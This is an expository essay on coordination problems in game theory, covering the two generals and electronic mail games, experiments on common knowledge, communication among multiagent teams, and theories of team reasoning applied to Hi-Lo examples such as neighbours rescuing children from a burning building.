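Sending once and attacking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. This beats inaction if the chance of losing the message is below one in eleven. Waiting for a confirmation makes the plan slightly worse, because it mostly moves the risk of a lone attack from A to B rather than reducing it. Sending a second copy of the message works much better.

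The generals can limit the risk of disagreeing even if an enemy decides which messages get through. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, examine a method by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch in which the generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. One general secretly draws a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in the messages. Each general keeps a count and adds one to it on learning that the other's count is at least as high. At the end, a general who knows the secret number attacks if their own count is at least that number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if their counts differ and the secret number equals the higher one. The enemy cannot read the number, so this happens with probability at most 1/*R*, which means the generals need a hundred rounds to bring the risk down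 to 1 per cent. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk in *R* rounds if it must also produce an attack whenever every message arrives and no attack whenever either general starts out opposed.

Accidental losses are much easier to deal with. *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (Patt-Shamir, 2026) gives the exact minimum chance of disagreement between two agents who each start with a 0 or a 1 and must settle on one value, keeping their starting value if it is the same. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of failing, that minimum is 0.01 to the power *r* after *r* rounds, or one in a million after three.

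### More confirmations, less confidence

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which many successful messages still do not lead to coordination. In terms of the two generals, the players are not a team, since a general who attacks alone loses 100 personally while the one who stays in camp gets 0. Opportunities to attack arise on slightly fewer than half of all nights, and only A sees them. When one arises, A's computer sends a message to B's. The computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, until one is lost. Each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

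The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets the chance of an opportunity at 49 per cent. If each message again has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, the argument runs like this:

1. If there is no opportunity, A stays in camp.
2. If B hears nothing, either there was no opportunity (51 per cent) or there was one and the message got lost (0.49 per cent). The first is about a hundred times as likely, so B stays in camp.
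3. If A's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation, either the message got lost (1 per cent) or the confirmation did (0.99 per cent). So it is slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing and is staying in camp. Attacking would be worth about −45 to A at best, and staying in camp is worth 0.
4. The same comparison then applies to B after one confirmation, to A after two messages, and so on without end.

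The generals never attack, even on a night when a hundred messages have got through.

With a shared objective, the argument fails at the third step. If B has heard and attacks alone, the team loses 100 whether or not A is safe in camp. Staying in camp is then worth about −50 to A and attacking about −45, so A should attack if B attacks on hearing. A selfish general needs to be more than 91 per cent sure that the other will attack, but a member of a team needs to be only 48 per cent sure. "Nobody ever attacks" is still an equilibrium for the team, but no longer the only one.

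Even selfish generals could coordinate if they switched off the automatic confirmations. A would then be 99 per cent sure that the single message had arrived, and both would do best to attack. The confirmations hurt coordination because they stop only when one gets lost, so whoever sent the last message always thinks it probably failed.

The number of levels of knowledge is therefore a poor measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. *Approximate common knowledge and co-ordination* (Morris and Shin) reviews an alternative called common *p*-belief. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on without end. When A sends one message without confirmations and it arrives, its arrival is common 0.99-belief, although A does not know that B knows anything. In the electronic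 mail game, the opportunity never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more, however many messages arrive. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) warns that definitions of common knowledge that are equivalent for certain knowledge become very different when it is replaced by belief with probability *p*, so the right definition depends on the question.

### Do people notice the difference?

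*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested whether people can tell common knowledge from a few levels of shared knowledge. In its "Canteen Dilemma", two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must go to either the canteen or their office. They want to have coffee together, but only if both arrive before 9:00. In each round, players lost about one cent if both chose the canteen in time, two cents if both chose the office, and up to $9.21 if they chose differently or went to the canteen too late.

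Someone who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague who arrives at 9:00 and has to go to the office, so the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and sees this risk. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time, back to 8:10. If the players ever go to the canteen, some pair of arrival times will send them to different places. The only plan without this risk is for both always to go to the office, which would leave each player with $9.80 of their initial $10 after ten rounds.

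Bolander and colleagues ran the game with 680 people recruited online, who played up to ten rounds, and two groups of university students (80 and 42 people), who played up to thirty. The online players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of their 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. The students, who played for imaginary money, did somewhat better. Most players who arrived at 8:40 or earlier went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. In nearly half of the pairs where someone arrived at 8:50, the two players made different choices. Players did not move towards the safe plan as the rounds went on.

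Afterwards, the experimenters asked participants what arrival time would be safe for the canteen if the two colleagues could agree on one beforehand. Fewer than 4 per cent said there was no such time, and about three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both colleagues had arrived before 9:00. Bolander et al. acknowledge that some participants may have meant "common knowledge" only in its everyday sense, but the answers about a safe time do not depend on that phrase.

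The players' choices are weaker evidence of a mistake than their answers. The players could not agree on a plan, and when almost everyone else goes to the canteen at 8:30, going there at 8:20 is a best reply. The safe plan is also best only because having coffee together paid just one cent more than going to the office. If all pairs of arrival times are equally likely, players who go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00 meet there in four cases out of six and choose differently in one. Their plan would be better than the safe one if the extra pay for having coffee together were more than a quarter of what a mismatch costs.

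### Losing sight of one teammate

In many teams, agents keep adjusting their actions to what they see the others doing, and a broken link leaves one agent unable to see another. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, ask how much harm this does. In their model, agent 1 can no longer see agent 2's action, so it must replace its real payoffs with estimates that do not depend on that action.

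In a common-interest game, agent 1 can assume that agent 2 is doing whatever is best for the team, given everyone else's actions. Under this assumption, the team optimum remains an equilibrium and no new equilibria appear. At any equilibrium, agent 2 is making a best reply, so agent 1's assumption is true. But some of the existing equilibria may be bad, and this result doesn't determine which one the team will reach.

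Brown and colleagues therefore study agents who revise their actions one at a time, usually choosing a best reply but occasionally something worse. In a common-interest game where every agent sees all the others' actions, the team spends nearly all its time at the optimum if these mistakes are rare enough. This can fail if just one link is missing, so that agent 1 has to estimate agent 2's action. Even if that action never changes the payoff by more than a tiny amount, there are games in which the team ends up arbitrarily far below the optimum, whatever reasonable method agent 1 uses for its estimates.

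Oddly, the team is safer if none of the other agents can see agent 2 either. If they all make the same optimistic assumption, they work with the same estimates, and the team loses at most the small amount that agent 2's action can affect. A single broken link instead leaves agent 1 pursuing a slightly different goal from the rest. Brown and colleagues suggest that deliberately cutting the remaining links to an agent might sometimes be worthwhile, but they say this needs more study before anyone treats it as design advice.

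### When a message is worth its cost

If sending messages carries no penalty and they always arrive, a team never does worse by sharing everything its members observe. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Multiagent Teamwork*, prove this by noting that agents who know more can always act as they would have with less information. Such communication also makes planning easier, since the team can plan as a single agent would.

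When sending a message has drawbacks, whether it is worth sending depends on what the listener would do without it. In Pynadath and Tambe's example, a transport helicopter and an armed escort cross enemy territory with a radar somewhere on the route. The transport has to fly low and slowly until it learns that the escort has destroyed the radar, and it may or may not see the explosion for itself. Suppose the news would save it ten minutes, there is a 60 per cent chance that it has not seen the explosion, and sending a message is as bad for the team as a four-minute delay. The message is worth sending because it saves six minutes on average. Near the destination, the news would save only five minutes, or three on average, so the escort should not send it.

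Pynadath and Tambe compared three simple policies with the best decision the escort could make on destroying the radar. They varied both the cost of a message and the transport's chance of seeing the explosion, and measured the reward that each policy lost:

| Policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Report if the expected cost of silence exceeds the cost of a message | 0.063 | 0.587 |

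The third policy comes from a teamwork program called STEAM. It still performs somewhat worse than it could because it uses one fixed estimate of the harm from not reporting, although the news helps more when the transport has further to go. Always reporting does worst when messages carry a large penalty and the transport would probably have seen the explosion anyway.

The escort can do slightly better still if it can wait before deciding whether to send a message. When the transport is likely to see the explosion, the best policy is to wait one step after destroying the radar and watch how far the transport moves. If the transport has sped up, it already knows the radar is destroyed, and the escort does not need to send the message.

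## Can each agent find the best joint action by maximising expected utility?

Suppose the two neighbours in the burning building cannot hear each other. It is common knowledge between them that room A holds two children and room B one, that both want to save as many as possible, and that both maximise expected utility. Almost anyone would say that they should go to A. But when neighbour 1 tries to derive this, the reasoning goes round in a circle:

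1. Neighbour 1 should go to A if neighbour 2 is likely enough to go there (the chance must be above one third), and otherwise to B.
2. So neighbour 1 has to predict what neighbour 2 will do.
3. Neighbour 2 is rational, and so will go to A if neighbour 1 seems likely enough to go there.
4. So neighbour 1 has to know what neighbour 2 expects neighbour 1 to do, which is the very thing neighbour 1 is trying to decide.

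This is the Hi-Lo puzzle. Colman and colleagues conclude that the standard assumptions of game theory give neither player a reason to choose High. The assumptions even allow both to choose Low, each correctly expecting the other to do so.

The fact that room A stands out doesn't help. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that a player has no reason to pick the option that stands out without some reason to expect the other player to pick it. Knowing that the solution must be an equilibrium isn't enough either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a game has exactly one rational solution, that solution must be an equilibrium, because each player could predict the other's part and would make a best reply to it. In the fire, "both go to A" and "both go to B" are both equilibria.

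### Starting from even odds

One could break the circle by arguing that neighbour 1 knows nothing about where neighbour 2 will go, and so should treat the two rooms as equally likely. Going to A then has an expected utility of ½ × 2 = 1 and going to B has an expected utility of ½ × 1 = ½, so neighbour 1 goes to A. This calculation relies on the principle of indifference, under which events should be given equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another.

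Colman and colleagues reply that the argument is self-refuting. If it is sound, neighbour 2 can follow it too and will certainly go to A. Neighbour 1 can work this out, and so cannot still believe that the chance of this is one half.

One reply is that the conclusion survives, because certainty that neighbour 2 will go to A is an even better reason to go there. Daniel Hausman proposed a version of this reply in 2003. In his version, neighbour 1 need only believe that the chance of neighbour 2 going to A is at least one half, and that neighbour 2 believes the same about neighbour 1. Each can then infer that the other will go to A. Colman and colleagues object that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because nothing in the game supports "at least one half" any more than "at least three quarters", or certainty. The same steps could also lead to B. If each neighbour believed that the chance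 of the other going to A was at most one quarter, each could infer that the other would go to B.

Even odds also depend on how the agents count their options. Suppose each neighbour faces four doors, one leading to room A and three to room B. The rooms hold the same children as before, and it doesn't matter which door a neighbour uses to enter a room. A neighbour who treats the doors as equally likely puts the chance that the other goes to A at one quarter. A is then worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.75, so both neighbours now choose B by the same reasoning that led them to choose A.

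Theories of limited reasoning depth keep the calculation but avoid the contradiction, because each player believes that the other reasons less deeply. In cognitive hierarchy theory, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, a level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player makes a best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes a best reply to a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. In the original fire, a level-1 neighbour goes to A because of the even-odds calculation, and so does everyone at a higher level.

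Colman and colleagues call this belief patronising and doubt that people hold it. Two equally capable agents who held it would both be wrong about each other. Colman and colleagues also point out that the theory fails in the stag hunt, where a hunter who expects the other to choose at random gets 4.5 on average from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting a hare. This objection doesn't apply to a team. If both hunters cared only about their total catch, the stag would be worth 13 on average and a hare 11, so they would hunt the stag. The four doors are a problem even for a team, since every neighbour from level 1 upwards would go to B. The theory may well describe how people with limited patience choose, but two agents who know that they reason equally well can't use it to decide what to do.

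### Making the best equilibrium a rule

In their 1988 theory of how players select an equilibrium, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made it an axiom that rational players do their parts in an equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others, meaning that it is better for every player. This solves the fire example directly, but they offered the axiom only as a stopgap and acknowledged that it does not explain why High seems so obviously right.

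Harsanyi abandoned the axiom in 1995, persuaded by Robert Aumann's argument about the stag hunt. A hunter who intends to catch a hare gets 8 if the other goes after the stag and 7 if the other also goes after a hare. So whichever animal a hunter intends to hunt, he wants the other to go after the stag and will promise to do the same. The other hunter therefore learns nothing from the promise, and even hunters who can talk beforehand have no guarantee of reaching the best equilibrium.

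This argument does not apply to agents with a shared objective, because they have no reason to lie. For a team, the only problem with the axiom is that it asserts the conclusion without deriving it.

Gauthier (1975), in *Coordination*, had already tried to show that much the same rule fits with individual maximising. Under his principle of coordination, if one equilibrium is at least as good for everyone as each of the others, and better for someone, every player should do their part in it. He was answering Hodgson, who had used a Hi-Lo game to argue that agents who each maximise the good may have no decisive reason to choose High. Gauthier replied that maximising leaves the choice open, and that a further rule may settle it if that rule never conflicts with maximising. He thought his rule kept to the spirit of maximising because a player who follows it considers only consequences and aims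 for the highest utility.

The two do not conflict, but Sugden argues that the principle answers a different question from the one an individual maximiser faces. He imagines a coach telling the two footballers to play right because that gives the team its best chance of scoring. One player objects that playing right is good only if the other does it too, and that the coach hasn't given the other player a reason either. The player wants to know what to do given what the other will do, but the coach has told them what to do together.

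Sugden compares Gauthier's approach to imagining an authoritative book that tells every player of every game what to choose. If everyone accepted the book, each player would maximise expected utility by obeying it, whether it recommended High or Low. To show that only a book recommending High deserves this authority, Gauthier would have to derive its advice from individual maximising, and he does not do so.

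Gauthier restricted how the principle can be used with three or more players. We may not fix the action it requires of one player and then reapply it to the others, because they may have a different best equilibrium among themselves. This inconsistency can't arise for a team, because a joint action with the highest common payoff still has the highest when one member's part in it is fixed.

Gauthier also wanted to cover matching games in which every match is equally good. In his example, set in 1910, one person has agreed to meet another off the 12:05 train from Leicester to London. When it is too late to write, the first person realises that two trains arrive at that time, one at St Pancras and the other at Marylebone. St Pancras stands out because its line carries more passengers, and both people know this. But in Gauthier's view, a maximiser cannot treat this as a reason to go there, because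 it does not change the value of meeting there.

Gauthier's solution is for both people to redescribe their options. Each can "seek the station that stands out" or "ignore what stands out", which means picking a station at random. If a meeting is worth 5, both get 5 if both seek, and 2.5 on average otherwise. The redescribed game has one best equilibrium, so the principle applies, though it is hardly needed because seeking never does worse than ignoring. But the redescription leaves out a third option, "avoid the station that stands out", which would also be worth 5 if both people took it. With that option included, there are again two equally good equilibria, and the principle can't choose between them. Sugden concludes that Gauthier reaches the same result as Schelling, who simply let players use whatever clue they could both recognise.

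### Letting beliefs settle

All these arguments derive the answer in a single step. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of dynamic deliberation, agents approach it gradually. As *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993) explains, each agent starts with a probability for each of its own possible acts. It calculates each act's current expected utility and compares it with the average across all its acts, weighted by their current probabilities. It then shifts probability towards the acts that do better than average, and repeats the process.

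The agents know one another's starting probabilities and rules, so each can work through the others' calculations and update its predictions. Pacuit (2012) explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that an agent does not just choose whatever looks best after the first calculation, because its decision might change if further deliberation changes its expectations.

Skyrms proved that under these conditions, deliberation comes to rest only at an equilibrium. It need not be the best one. In the fire, suppose both neighbours start by giving A the same probability *p*. Under one of Skyrms's rules, the new probability of an act is its old probability multiplied by the value of the act and divided by the current average. For A, this gives 2*p*²/(2*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). From three different starting points, the probability of going to A develops like this:

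| Stage | Start at 0.50 | Start at 0.35 | Start at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 4 | over 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.004 |

If both neighbours start above one third, they end up in A, and if both start below it, they end up in B. If they start at exactly one third, they stay undecided. They can also end up in B when only one of them starts below one third. For example, if neighbour 1 starts at 60 per cent and neighbour 2 at 10 per cent, both are at 25 per cent after one stage, and they go on to B.

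Hunter argues in *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) that this method does not give act utilitarians, who each choose the act with the best expected consequences, what they need in coordination problems. For example, the neighbours who end up in B make no mistakes at any stage, and each does what is best given what the other is likely to do, but they have only worked out the consequences of the beliefs they started with.

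Someone might insist that rational agents start with equal probabilities. That would send the neighbours to A in the original fire, but to B if there are three doors to B and only one to A. Harper has another example in which an even start leads to a poor result, though its players do not share an objective. Player 1 can take a safe option that gives both players 1, or choose left or right, in which case player 2 has to guess which. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1's payoffs are:

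| | Player 2 guesses left | Player 2 guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes the safe option** | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses left** | 3 | −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses right** | 2 | −1 |

If player 2 is equally likely to guess left or right, each of those moves has an expected payoff of 0.5 for player 1, so player 1 gradually shifts to the safe option. Player 1 remains as likely to choose left as right, so player 2 never has a reason to favour either guess. Each player ends up with a payoff of 1, although player 1 could have received 3 without reducing player 2's payoff.

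Harper thinks rational players would do better by testing whether each act could be part of the solution. If right were player 1's part, player 2 would work this out and guess right, leaving player 1 with −1, so right fails the test. Player 2 can therefore infer that a player who gives up the safe option has chosen left. This makes left worth 3, so the safe option fails too. But players who reason this way know what to expect before they start deliberating, so they have little left to deliberate about. In the fire, the test does not help, because both rooms pass it. If A is the solution, neighbour 2 will be in A, so neighbour 1 should go there, and the same holds for B.

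### When one choice is evidence of another

So far, neighbour 1 has used the same probability for neighbour 2's choice when evaluating both rooms. Suppose instead that neighbour 1 thinks, "Whichever room I choose, someone reasoning as I do will probably choose it too." If the probability of ending up in the same room is *q* for either choice, choosing A has expected utility 2*q* and choosing B has expected utility *q*, so A is better for any *q* above zero.

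In Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, *q* is 1. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) describes superrationality as the view that if an answer is rational for one agent, it is rational for every agent in the same position. The agents therefore need to compare only the outcomes in which they all act alike, and the outcome with two children is better than the outcome with one.

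In a milder version, social projection theory, an agent treats its own choice as a sample of one from the population. If every share of people who would choose A is equally likely beforehand, one observed choice of A raises the probability that the next person chooses A from 1/2 to 2/3. Colman and colleagues show that, by this reasoning, the expected payoff is 4/3 from choosing A and 2/3 from choosing B.

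Wolfgang Spohn built a more general theory around such links. In his "dependency equilibrium", each agent does what is best given the probabilities of the others' acts conditional on its own. Both going to B also qualifies if each neighbour thinks they would find the other at A no more than half the time if they went there. To single out A, the agents also need either a belief that their choices match or a rule for selecting the best equilibrium.

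Causal decision theorists reject this approach. They hold that an act's expected utility depends on what the act would cause, and neighbour 1 running to room A does not cause neighbour 2 to go there. In their view, neighbour 1 should therefore use the same probability for neighbour 2 being in A whichever room neighbour 1 is considering, so the circularity returns. Istrate notes that critics have called the approach they reject "magical thinking" and "voodoo causation".

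Colman and colleagues also object that a choice becomes evidence only once someone has made it, so that evidence cannot have been the reason for the choice. An agent could try to imagine each choice in turn, but an option that the agent considers and rejects is hardly evidence that others will take it. They also doubt that a single choice of one's own is much evidence compared with all one's past experience of other people. They accept, though, that some distinguished philosophers defend this kind of reasoning and that many people use it. A causal decision theorist can agree that two very similar agents will probably end up in the same room, but dispute that this gives either of them a reason to choose A, since two similar agents who both go to B match just as well.

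Colman and colleagues prefer a theory called strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which players choose as if the other could foresee their choice and make a best reply. Under that assumption, choosing A would bring the other to A and save two children, while choosing B would save one. Players need not believe that anyone can really foresee their choice, which makes the theory easier to accept as psychology. But it falls short as advice, because a neighbour with good grounds to expect the other in B should go to B, whatever the other would do if they could foresee that choice.

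Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, argues that individual maximisers can solve the puzzle if they evaluate their intentions as well as their acts. Suppose neighbour 2 can foresee what neighbour 1 intends. If neighbour 1 intends to go to A, neighbour 2 will go there too, so this is the best intention for neighbour 1 to form. It is also rational to carry out, because neighbour 2 will be there. Agents who form an intention only when the intended act is already the best one never form the intention to go to A, since going to A becomes the best act only after they have formed it.

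Weirich's argument works if neighbour 2 can foresee neighbour 1's intention, perhaps because neighbour 1 has announced it or is known to take the lead. Weirich acknowledges that he assumes such knowledge without explaining where it comes from. The neighbours in the fire lack this knowledge because neither has heard from the other.

Linked choices cause trouble when the agents need to act differently. If the two people on a dropped call are certain to do the same thing, they can't reconnect by both ringing or both waiting, and tossing coins does not help if the coins always land alike. In Hofstadter's own example, the Platonia dilemma, one of twenty people can win a prize by sending in their name, provided that nobody else does. Istrate shows that the best rule for all of them to share is to send in their name with probability 1/20, which is the same 1/*n* rule that suited the radio stations.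 Istrate also proves that finding the best shared random rule can be NP-hard, even in games with two players in identical positions.

Ties are just as much of a problem. In a matching game with several equally good options, an agent that expects the others to choose the same option it does expects any of these options to succeed, so it has no reason to prefer one. If *k* agents each pick at random from *r* tied options, they all match with probability 1/*r*ᵏ⁻¹, which is 1/16 for three agents and four options.

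In *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, MacIntosh (1992) argues that some coordination problems have no rational solution even when the agents can communicate and know all the relevant facts. The title refers to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. MacIntosh's remedy, if a lottery is available, is for the agents to commit themselves to following its result.

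Once neighbour 1 has a probability for where neighbour 2 will go, expected-utility theory identifies neighbour 1's best reply. It also ranks their joint plans, with both going to A at the top. A planner who could direct both neighbours would need only this ranking. A neighbour acting alone also needs a reason to expect the other to follow the best plan, unless, as theories of team reasoning propose, each can reason directly from that plan to their own part in it.

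## Does it help to ask "What should we do?"

In the burning building, neighbour 1 has been asking "What should I do?", and the answer depends on what neighbour 1 expects neighbour 2 to do. Neighbour 1 can answer "What should we do?" without any such prediction, because the table shows that they save the most children if both go to A. According to theories of team reasoning, a person can infer their own part directly from this answer. Bacharach and Sugden developed the fullest versions of these theories, and Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as premises and a conclusion.

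### The premises and the conclusion

Seen from the viewpoint of one member, the argument runs like this:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
3. It is common knowledge in the group that every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in the group that one particular joint action gives the group a higher payoff than any other.

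Therefore, I should do my part in that joint action.

Identifying with a group, in this sense, means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective, which is more than wanting what the other members want. Two neighbours who both want to save as many children as possible satisfy premise 3, but each may still see the fire as a problem for one person who has to guess what the other will do. In that case premise 2 is false and the conclusion does not follow.

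If the neighbours satisfy all four premises, each concludes "I should go to A". No premise mentions where the other neighbour will go, so the reasoning isn't circular.

Neighbour 1 can still predict what neighbour 2 will do, but only after reaching the conclusion. If the premises hold for one member, they also hold for the other, so neighbour 1 can infer that a rational neighbour 2 is also on the way to A. Each is then making a best reply, although neither used that fact to decide.

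Gold and Sugden take their test of validity from Bacharach, who counted a way of reasoning as valid for a class of games if it leads only to choices that tend to succeed, as measured by the payoffs. They also point out that a person can apply the four premises to a group of one. Premise 2 then means only "I think of myself as an agent", and the conclusion is the ordinary advice to take the best available action. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for one person but rejects it for two has to find something wrong with treating a group as an agent.

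Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that only individuals reason, and that "we" is one of the concepts they reason with. This is their answer to the possible objection that wanting and choosing happen in individual minds, and that a group has no mind. Some philosophers call a group an agent only if it can form judgements and keep them consistent. Two strangers pushing a car would fail that test, but each can still work out what "we" should do.

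A neighbour who goes to A may not have reasoned in this way, since someone who gave the two rooms even odds would go there too. In Gold and Sugden's view, only the team reasoner has a collective intention, the kind people have when they act together, as when one stirs a sauce while the other pours. Earlier accounts of collective intentions had trouble excluding ordinary equilibria, in which each person merely adapts to what they expect the other to do. Gold and Sugden distinguish collective intentions by the reasoning that led to them. Kurata (2025), in *チーム推論の理論* ("The Theory of Team Reasoning"), likewise connects team reasoning with social ontology, the philosophical study of groups and institutions, because both add a "we" to the individual "I".

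### Do people choose to reason as a team?

Bacharach thought that nobody starts asking "What should we do?" because an argument shows that it would be useful. In his theory, people approach a situation with a frame, the set of concepts they use to think about it, and they can reason as a team only if "we" is among those concepts. He compared this to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A game tends to bring "we" to mind if it has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other joint action. Bacharach expected Hi-Lo games to do this normally and the prisoner's dilemma to do it less reliably, since a player there may be struck by the danger of betrayal. One person can also influence another's frame, for instance by asking "Would you like to dance?"

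Sugden holds that each person decides whether to endorse team reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this decision to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough other countries have ratified it. A person is committed on endorsing team reasoning, but the commitment leads to no action until they have reason to believe that the others have made it too. Experience or a public promise could give them that assurance. For example, people who regularly see strangers give each other directions may infer that others in their society reason in this way, but they would still have to decide whether to do so themselves. Sugden claims only that many people endorse team reasoning, not that it is valid for every rational person.

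Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, breaks the process into steps. A person has to notice that the group could act together, come to see the group's goal as a reason relevant to the choice, and then act on that reason. In Sugden's theory, people move from noticing to acting by making decisions, while in Bacharach's, a psychological process moves them. In both theories, a person cannot make this move by asking which step would best serve their existing aims. Petersson discusses the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's contrary assumption that people can rationally choose to switch between the individual and the collective perspective.

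The two theories differ on what someone should do when they doubt that the other members will cooperate. Sugden wants to explain cooperation that benefits everyone involved, so his team reasoner will not risk cooperating alone in a prisoner's dilemma while the other player gains. Bacharach's team reasoner may accept that risk if cooperating gives the group a better result on average.

This reason for demanding assurance disappears when the agents share an objective. If neighbour 1 goes to A and finds nobody there, neighbour 2 has gained nothing at neighbour 1's expense. A neighbour who insisted on complete assurance would refuse to reason as a team member even if the other were 99 per cent likely to do so, and would then return to the original circular reasoning. Bacharach's version is more useful for agents who share an objective but are unsure of one another.

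### Unreliable teams

Bacharach called his version circumspect team reasoning. Each member independently comes to think as a team member with some probability *w*, and those who do know *w*. They look for the best rule for themselves to follow, allowing for the members who will not follow it. Gold and Sugden work this out for the prisoner's dilemma, and the same method applies to the fire.

Suppose that a neighbour who does not think as a team member always runs to B, perhaps because it is nearer. If the rule for team reasoners is "go to A", there are three possibilities:

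- Both neighbours reason as a team, with probability *w*², and save two children.
- Exactly one does, with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and they save nobody.
- Neither does, with probability (1 − *w*)², and they save the child in B.

The average is 2*w*² + (1 − *w*)², which equals 1 − 2*w* + 3*w*². If the rule is "go to B", both neighbours always end up there and save one child. So "go to A" is better when 3*w*² is greater than 2*w*, which means *w* is above two thirds. Giving the two neighbours different rules never helps, because they would then save at most the one child in B, and only some of the time.

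Suppose that team reasoners already follow the rule "go to A", and that neighbour 1 looks for a best reply. Neighbour 2 will be in A with probability *w*, so A is the best reply when *w* exceeds the earlier threshold of one third.

| *w* | Average if team reasoners go to A | Average if they go to B | Value to neighbour 1 of A, if the rule is "go to A" | Value to neighbour 1 of B, if the rule is "go to A" |
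|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

When *w* is one half, team reasoners who go to A save three quarters of a child on average. They would do better if they all went to B, but none of them can improve the result by switching alone. "Go to A" is therefore a person-by-person optimum but not the team optimum, and a neighbour who only checks for best replies will never discover this. This case fits Bacharach's general result, reported by Gold, that the best rule for a team is always an equilibrium among individuals who share its objective, but some of those equilibria are not the best rule.

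Team reasoning therefore differs from best-reply reasoning among people who want the same thing, and it does not always lead to High. If a match on High is worth *a* and a match on Low is worth *b*, the team should aim for High only when *w* is above 2*b*/(*a* + *b*), twice the threshold for a best reply. In Sugden's football example, where right is only slightly better than left, right is the better rule only when *w* is above 0.95.

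The figure of two thirds comes from probabilities that apply before anyone knows who will think as a team member. Neighbour 1, already thinking as one, might instead compare 2*w*, the value of going to A, with the 1 that "go to B" guarantees, and favour the rule "go to A" whenever *w* is above one half. But that comparison leaves out the occasions when neighbour 1 runs to B without thinking and neighbour 2 goes to A for nothing. The choice of rule must account for these occasions too, because the rule covers them.

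The assumption that everyone else picks Low also matters a lot. Individual reasoning does not lead to Low the way it leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If the neighbours who do not reason as a team tossed a coin instead, "go to A" would be the better rule for any *w* above zero.

### Why should anyone start?

Someone who does not yet think as a member of a team may want a reason to start. The philosopher Susan Hurley proposed that people should ask which groups could act as agents in their circumstances, and then help to bring about the best of them. In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), Browne argues that Hurley fails to show that people must become team members to benefit from coordination, and that they will often do better by reasoning as individuals. Browne's more general objection is that the conditions that make team reasoning rational also make it unnecessary. In the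 fire, neighbour 1 would need good grounds to expect neighbour 2 to be in A, but anyone with those grounds can reason as an individual and go to A as the best reply.

This is convincing for a newcomer who joins people already known to choose High, since the newcomer can copy them. It is less convincing when both people are in the same position. If each waits for grounds to expect the other in A, neither will get any, because people can use best-reply reasoning to act on such an expectation but not to form one. In Gold and Sugden's argument, the expectation about what the members will do follows from facts about how they see the problem.

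Browne's objection still shows how much the argument depends on premise 2. Two strangers at a fire have little evidence, apart from the situation itself, about how the other sees it. Bacharach claims that a Hi-Lo game normally makes people think as "we". If true, this would supply the missing evidence, but it is a claim about psychology, and the argument itself gives no reason to believe it.

Another doubt is whether "I should go to A" follows from "we should both go to A". Bacharach treated this as a matter of logic. In his example, anyone who accepts that two people ought both to keep left as they pass has thereby accepted that they ought to keep left themselves. Gold notes that not everyone accepts the rule of logic behind this. Even if both neighbours should go to A, neighbour 2 might be panicking and certain to go to B, and then neighbour 1 should not go to A alone. Gold replies that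 ordinary decision theory has the same difficulty with a single person over time. Someone who makes a plan today relies on a later self to carry it out, and the later self may have reasons to do something else.

### Is it only a change of preferences?

Richer individual preferences, such as a dislike of inequality or a desire to return kindness, may not fully explain cooperation, although many economists would prefer to explain it that way. Gold and Sugden illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. If both players care only about the average payoff instead of their own, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to each, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. They no longer have a conflict of interest, but they have a coordination problem with two equilibria, since defecting is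 still the best reply to a player who defects.

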